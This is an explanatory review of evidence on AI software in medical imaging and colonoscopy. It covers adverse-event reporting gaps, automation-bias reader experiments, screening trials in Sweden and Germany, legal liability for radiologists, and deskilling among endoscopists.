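The number of reports can barely rise even when many more cancers are missed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose hospitals use a product on a million mammograms a year, including 8,000 with cancer, and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Radiologists find half of the cancers the software misses. For one in 20 of the rest, someone later checks both the old image and the software's output, and one in 10 of those checks leads to a report. The number of cancers missed by both the software and the radiologists would rise from 400 to 800 a year, while the number of reports would rise from about two to four.

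| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software misses | 800 | 1,600 |
| Cancers the radiologist also misses | 400 | 800 |
| Misses traced to the software | 20 | 40 |
| Reports filed | 2 | 4 |

The software and the radiologists together now miss 400 more cancers a year, but the FDA receives only two more reports, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so a regulator could not infer 800 missed cancers from four reports.

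A low count is more informative about faults that users can see, such as crashes, flipped images and results attached to the wrong patient. The recall records contain many such faults, so the system detects some of them. But comparing two products requires knowing how often hospitals use each one, which MAUDE does not record. A high count can also mislead, because some manufacturers may be more careful about reporting.

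Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to a product's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. The FDA would then learn about some risks before anyone traced an injury to the software. If manufacturers also had to report how many scans the software had processed, the FDA could at least compare products by their rates of reported problems.

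## Reader experiments: what wrong suggestions do to clinicians

A hospital rarely finds out when its software and its radiologist miss the same cancer, but researchers can set up this situation in a reader study. They choose images whose correct reading is known, show clinicians a wrong suggestion on some of them, and count how often the clinicians follow it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own evidence, even when that output is only the absence of a warning. Readers make an error of commission when they act on a false flag, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot. They make an error of omission when they overlook a cancer because the software marked nothing and they became less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that older kinds of automation led people to make both errors in aviation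 and similar work.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite an earlier study of computer-aided detection in which one group of readers interpreted mammograms with the software and another group without it. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it reported cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. The groups consisted of different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

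### Suggestions the researchers made up

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to almost certainly cancer and helps determine the next step in care. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

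Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

These figures compare results with good advice to results with bad advice, so a drop of 60 points includes any help from the correct suggestions as well as any harm from the wrong ones. A wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to similar care. But ratings can make readers look more independent than they are. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written cases, some with misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases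 where trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 92 radiologists, who rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. The researchers made 8 of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Experience made no significant difference this time, perhaps because more than half of the participants read fewer than 10 mammograms a week. When radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

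Bernstein and colleagues also measured how readers did alone. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They did this once unaided and three times with sham AI results, with at least a month between sessions. The sham AI called 4 of the cancers normal and 8 of the healthy X-rays abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

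Without AI, the remaining five missed an estimated 2.7% of the four cancers. With AI, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. On the eight healthy X-rays, they asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI and between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. This is more direct evidence of harm because the same people had judged the same images without AI. But four cancers and five readers make only 20 readings per session, so each reading counts for 5 percentage points.

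### A marketed product and an eye tracker

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included many real mistakes by a commercial AI product from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI.

| Type of case | Cases | Median result without AI | Median result with AI |
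|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 14 | 71% found | 39% found |
| Healthy, but falsely flagged | 14 | 21% cleared | 39% cleared |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader went from finding 10 to finding 5 or 6. The fixed order of the sessions does not easily explain the fall, because practice with the same images should have improved the readers' performance.

The readers did better with the AI on healthy cases it had falsely flagged, whereas the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment did worse. The display may explain the difference. Bernstein's sham AI simply labelled an X-ray "abnormal", while Lunit's software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall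 when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

Both results could also have occurred if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second session, because they would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this, because the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47.

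Over a 25-second reading, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. Taib and colleagues take this to mean that readers searched less, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Experience may protect readers better against the AI's false flags than against findings it misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI had falsely flagged a scan, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The readers in Taib's study were also experienced, but they still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had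 not marked.

A change in gaze can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a marketed AI product, which Hall (2025) identifies as Transpara. Half of the mammograms were cancer cases. With the product, the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but chance could explain either change.

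With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the tumours (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast with their gaze (9.5% instead of 11.1%). Their total reading time hardly changed. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is if the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast gets less attention. The two eye-tracking studies are therefore compatible, since Taib and colleagues included many AI errors in their test to see what happens when the AI fails, while Gommers and colleagues measured the overall result.

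### Adding up gains and losses

Whether AI helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the AI flags a share *a* of all cancers. The radiologist finds a share *h* of the cancers it flags and a share *m* of those it misses. Together, the radiologist and the AI have a sensitivity of

a·h + (1 − a)·m.

In this example, the AI flags 900 of 1,000 cancers. A radiologist working alone would find 85% of those 900 and 71% of the other 100. The 32-point fall in the table comes from Taib and colleagues; the other figures are made up.

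| | Found among the 900 flagged | Found among the 100 missed by the AI | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 765 (85%) | 71 (71%) | 836 |
| With AI, which only distracts | 765 (85%) | 39 (39%) | 804 |
| With AI, which also helps | 797 (88.6%) | 39 (39%) | 836 |

The 32-point fall lowers overall sensitivity by only 3.2 points because it affects one cancer in ten. A gain of about 3.6 points on the cancers the AI flags would offset this. That seems achievable, since the 5.5-point sensitivity gain in the Gommers experiment already included any losses on cancers the AI missed.

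The last row has the same total as the first, but the women are not all the same. At least 32 women whose cancers the radiologist would have found without the AI now go undiagnosed, and at least 32 others get a diagnosis they would have missed. A screening programme that compares only the totals will see no change. It also cannot identify the women in the first group, because it has no record of what the radiologist would have decided without the AI.

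Those women may have something in common, such as the make of machine used to screen them. In the Swiss comparison of mammography machines, one threshold flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE images but 65.7% on Philips images. If radiologists responded to the AI as in the last row of the table, sensitivity would stay about the same for women screened on Siemens and GE machines but fall by nearly 9 percentage points for women screened on Philips machines. Much of that fall would not show in the programme's average.

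The same arithmetic shows why a radiologist is an unreliable backup for software that gets worse. Suppose an upgrade to the mammography machines causes the AI to miss 200 of the 900 cancers it used to flag, and the radiologist finds 39% of those 200 instead of 88.6%. Together they now find 99 fewer cancers per 1,000. A radiologist who had always ignored the AI would find as many as before. The example probably exaggerates the loss, because cancers that the AI used to flag may be easier to see than the ones in Taib's test. But the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), similarly warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI might overlook a change after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

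### When errors are rare and the patients are real

The AI in these experiments was wrong much more often than a hospital would accept. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in their main set, and the AI in Taib's test was wrong on 47% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures from Dratsch's simulated system do not apply directly to clinical practice.

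A high error rate inflates the total harm, but it doesn't necessarily make a reader more likely to follow any one error. Readers may grow wary if they keep seeing bad suggestions, and they may stop checking once they have seen hundreds of good ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports results for a much more accurate model. Eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue from microscope images with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, a pathologist who had been right without AI adopted its wrong answer.

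That is 0.2% of all readings. The share is low because the AI was rarely wrong, not because the pathologists reliably caught its errors. In 81 of the 120 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the AI could have misled a pathologist who was right, and it did so in 12 of them, or at least 31%. With the AI, the pathologists improved more often than they got worse.

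Time pressure also differs between experiments and the clinic. In the online experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment often took part on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than on a normal shift.

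In several of these tests, half or more of the cases had cancer, compared with about 8 in 1,000 women at screening. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a higher share of cancers can unconsciously change how readily radiologists call an image abnormal. In screening, an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal, so radiologists have more reason to relax when the AI marks nothing. Experiments with so many cancers could therefore underestimate errors of omission.

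The readers' decisions in these experiments could not harm patients, and most of the experiments involved few readers. The readers in Taib's study also had little practice with AI. Regular users might learn where it tends to fail, or they might come to rely on it more. Only results from real screening can show which effect is larger.

It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

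Radiologists may be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist read each mammogram after either AI or another radiologist had read it first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. A hospital that replaces one of two human readers with AI therefore has to compare the AI's influence on the remaining reader with that of the colleague it replaces.

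### Do explanations help?

Radiologists might reject a wrong answer more easily if they could see why the AI gave it. Saliency maps are an obvious way to try to show this, although they are unreliable for finding shortcuts. The experiments give conflicting results on whether the maps help clinicians.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and saliency maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without the map and 32 (17.8%) with it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced pair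 improved the most, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) got a much less encouraging result when they asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge the likely cause of patients' acute breathing failure from chest X-rays and other details. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A deliberately biased AI model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw explanations. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

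Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant benefit from heatmaps. The three experiments differed in ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Pesapane and colleagues | Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Jabbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 breast radiologists | 92 radiologists, in two linked experiments | 457 hospital clinicians |
| Comparison | Same readers, maps always last | Separate groups, chosen at random | Separate groups, chosen at random |
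| Wrong advice | Ratings moved by one category | Ratings moved by one or two categories | Output of a biased model |
| Map or explanation | Made from the AI model | Drawn by a radiologist | Highlighted irrelevant features |
| Effect | Wrong following fell from 36.1% to 17.8% | No significant difference | Accuracy 2.3 points higher (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2) |

The order of the sessions is the main weakness of the positive result. The radiologists had read every mammogram twice and seen 60 altered ratings before they saw the maps. They could have remembered some images or learned to distrust the AI, so the fall might have been just as large in a third session without maps. Showing half of the radiologists the maps before the plain AI ratings could have separated the effect of the maps from the effect of practice.

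The way they created the errors may also have biased the results in favour of the maps. If they changed a rating but kept the model's original map, the two might not have matched, and a careful reader could have noticed. When a model makes a genuine mistake, its map comes from the same mistaken calculation as its rating, so the two may look consistent.

On the other hand, Jabbour's participants were not radiologists and may not have realised that a highlighted bone had nothing to do with pneumonia. Breast specialists can better judge whether a highlighted patch of breast tissue looks suspicious. The confidence interval is also consistent with explanations recovering up to 7 of the 11 lost points. However, the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment should have been able to use the heatmaps, and they opened them in 83% of the cases where they could, with no measurable benefit.

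*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports gains too, but it tested only four radiologists, who had already classified the same 200 images twice. The two experiments that randomly assigned participants to groups are better evidence, and neither supports relying on explanations as a safeguard. Pesapane himself warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Explanations also help least when the software misses an abnormality, because it then has no suspicious finding to explain.

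### Reading first, hiding scores and training

Pesapane also advises radiologists to form an opinion before they open the AI's output. A reader who has already noticed a tumour won't overlook it if the AI fails to mark it, but may still dismiss it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite studies of older detection software in which readers did worse when they could see its marks from the start. In one study, they read faster but found fewer cancers.

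Pesapane's own experiment suggests that reading the images first does not protect radiologists enough from wrong AI ratings. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating only after an initial reading changed to its wrong answer in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), barely better than the 36.1% for those who saw it beforehand. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, but others had trusted the AI more than themselves. Among those who changed their confidence but not their rating, trust in the AI was the main reason.

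Gommers and colleagues are running experiments on when to show AI information, according to RSNA. The National School of Healthcare Science describes an NHS eye-tracking study in which each clinician reads chest X-rays in two sessions, with the AI result shown first in one and second in the other. This lets half the participants start with each order, which avoids the problem in Pesapane's design. Even if reading the image before seeing the AI result turns out to prevent few errors, it gives the hospital the independent opinions it needs for monitoring.

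Hiding the AI's answer behind a button does not seem to discourage people from using it. When Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did this, the radiologists still opened the suggestion in 84% of cases. A more selective approach is to withhold the answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of software that sorts mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment in the uncertain ones.

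Average sensitivity was 95% with this software, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. The researchers presented these results at a conference in late 2026 and said larger studies were needed. The approach depends on the software correctly identifying which of its results are likely to be wrong. If it labels a cancer as a reliable negative, the radiologist could be less likely to catch it than before, because they have been told the result is dependable.

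Vendors could also lower the threshold for marking a finding so that the AI misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues recommend this because their readers coped well with false flags, but they advise against adding more marks. Doing both is hard without a better model. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time in the Taib experiment rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

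Training is the most popular proposal but has little evidence behind it. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggests teaching radiologists how the software reaches its results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a minimal version of training by showing some radiologists a short video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both. None of the videos made a significant difference to their errors, but this does not rule out that months of practice with feedback would work. Pesapane suggests that radiologists keep a one-line note of every disagreement with the AI, which would at least show them where it fails in their own department.

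Bernstein and colleagues found some benefit from drawing a box around the area that the sham AI flagged as suspicious. The share of unmarked cancers that radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on flagged X-rays and left more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, as the session with maps did in Pesapane's experiment, and the difference is only two or three readings out of 20.

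### The legal cost of disagreeing

Dratsch and Gommers both suggest that radiologists will rely less on AI if they feel accountable for their own decisions. Legal accountability could have the opposite effect, because if a radiologist dismisses an AI flag on a scan and the patient turns out to be ill, the flag becomes evidence against the radiologist.

Researchers led by Bernstein tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in made-up malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. The jurors sided with the patient 56% of the time when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had detected the bleeding, they sided with the patient 72.9% of the time, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors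 who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, the figure was 78.7%.

This gives radiologists a reason to act on flags they consider false, because ordering another scan is legally safer than dismissing a flag that turns out to be right. It gives them much less reason to trust the AI when it flags nothing, because reporting a finding the AI missed carries no comparable risk. Legal pressure could increase unnecessary tests, but it does not explain why readers overlook cancers the AI did not flag.

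The earlier chest X-ray experiment fits this pattern, though only weakly. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in some sessions that the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and in another session that it would delete them. The radiologists ordered unnecessary scans for 86.0% of falsely flagged X-rays when they thought the results would be kept and 80.5% when they thought the results would be deleted, a difference of about two readings out of 40. The difference for missed cancers was not significant. Routinely deleting the results would also make missed cancers harder to investigate.

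Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong is a less damaging remedy. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Giving jurors the error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital can supply these figures only if it has measured them, which gives it a legal reason to monitor its software.

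Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also help radiologists in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both versions, so the difference came from the reading procedure.

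Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims end in private settlements, which is why researchers use invented cases. Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, so their verdicts could differ from those in the experiments. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how their products perform.

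## Trials and routine use: cancers found and skills kept

Reader experiments show how clinicians respond when software is wrong. To find out whether the software does more good than harm, researchers have to count the cancers found and missed in real screening programmes. The first large counts came from the United States, where most clinics had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms.

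### Older software in US clinics

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and few clinics used it at first. In 2000 Congress required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay for it. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, the share of Medicare patients' screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. Medicare paid $19.13 for each use, which came to about $19.5 million in 2003. By 2008 US clinics used CAD for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

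Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) results, published in 2007. It covered 43 facilities, seven of which began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. In 2015 another team used records from the same research network to compare about 626,000 digital mammograms read with or without CAD between 2003 and 2009.

| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
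|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

With CAD, the seven facilities had about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women and found almost no extra cancers. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. The later study also found no benefit, even though CAD had been in wide use for years. This weakens the argument that the earlier results were poor because radiologists were still learning to use CAD and the software was an early version.

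The 2015 study also looked at radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). Since these were the same radiologists, the result can't be due to weaker radiologists being more likely to use CAD. But the patients whose mammograms were read with CAD may still have differed from the others, and the top of the interval is just below 1, which would mean no effect.

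The results may have been poor because the software marked too many harmless spots. If it puts one false mark on the average mammogram, and about 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist dismisses some 200 false marks for every cancer and may dismiss the mark on the cancer too. Alternatively, radiologists may have searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing, as readers in the earlier CAD experiment seem to have done. The screening records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

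Clinics kept using CAD anyway. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of US facilities with digital mammography had CAD in 2008 and 92.3% had it in 2016. A commentary quoted by Diagnostic Imaging argued that Congress should stop paying for CAD and that large evaluations should come before broad spending on a new technology.

### The Swedish trial

The evidence for deep-learning software is better. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the radiologists used the AI.

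The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had finished a first look and switched them on.

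The researchers showed radiologists the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on mammograms scored as low-risk and look harder at those scored as high-risk. The danger is that when a mammogram with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and the score has led that radiologist not to expect cancer.

| | With AI | Without AI |
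|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, did 44% fewer readings and recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

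The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that surface between screens. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it was within that limit. Because this range includes no difference, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

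The radiologists did not always follow the software. It labelled about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and they were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so less experienced readers might have recalled more.

The workflow also handled crashes safely. When the software failed to score 342 mammograms, the workflow sent them to standard reading, but it had no such protection against wrongly low scores.

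All the mammograms in the trial came from one model of GE machine, which limits how far the results apply to a programme with mixed equipment, such as the Swiss one. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have begun using AI and that starting requires little more than connecting it to existing IT systems. A region with other machines would be wise to check the AI's thresholds first.

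### Germany: alerts after the first reading

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the AI product Vara at 12 German sites with machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer, and the other 201,079 women were the control group.

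The software put a "normal" tag on the 57% of mammograms that looked least suspicious, and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. An alert appeared only if a radiologist judged one of those mammograms to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times, and they changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

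The adjustment matters a lot because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. That moved suspicious cases into the control group, so a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers. Several checks supported the new analysis, but it remains weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes Vara.

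*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar gain in the Danish national programme, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% with AI-assisted reading.

These results do not show that AI would improve on CAD's poor record in the United States. Much of the benefit in Sweden was that one radiologist with AI could replace two, but in the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram already.

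### How experiments and trials can both be right

In the reader experiments, radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them first, but in the screening studies, radiologists with AI caught more cancers overall. The German records give a rough idea of how both can happen in the same programme.

The software tagged some mammograms as normal in both groups, but only radiologists using the AI viewer saw the tag. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged mammograms in the control group and 20 among 154,891 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so seeing the tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

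The loss of 16 cancers is a rough estimate. Chance could just about explain it, and because radiologists chose which viewer to use, the two groups may have contained different kinds of mammogram. But the relative fall, about 45%, is close to that in the British eye-tracking experiment. That experiment deliberately included many cancers the AI had missed, whereas such cancers were a small share of those found in the German programme.

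The workflow may also have helped, because in both countries the software showed its marks only after the radiologist had looked at the image. But in one of the experiments, reading the image first gave little protection against wrong ratings, so the rarity of the AI's errors probably helped more.

A good trial result can therefore stop applying if the errors become more common. For example, the published sensitivity of 80.5% might no longer hold after an upgrade to the Swedish machines.

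### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Even if clinicians do better with AI, they may get worse at working without it. This decline, called deskilling, matters when the software fails or a clinician has to catch its mistakes. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box around possible polyps on the live video.

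Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. In the second period, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the first period and 22.4% in the second.

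Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They found no significant change between the first and last phases. The table compares the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find a polyp after exposure to AI.

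| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| AI-assisted procedures per doctor, on average | 39 | 134 |
| Timing of the second unaided test | AI-free days while AI was in use | After removal of the AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
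| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two periods differed in more ways than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of the unaided procedures. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly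 affects how much they find.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, a higher rate than on the AI-free days but lower than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Their attention may have slipped, with the AI making up only part of the loss, or something else may have lowered detection on both kinds of day, such as a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

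About 40 procedures with AI also seem unlikely to have destroyed a skill that these doctors had built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. Such a change could happen and reverse quickly.

The Norwegian trial fits that explanation, because it tested the doctors after they had stopped using the AI. Its result for experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall of more than about 5 percentage points, but one of 3 points is still possible. The trial also can't rule out a temporary decline on AI-free days, because there were no such days during the AI phase.

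In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed the same, so the adenomas that doctors missed were probably mostly small. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so its results would not show any increase in missed polyps of that size.

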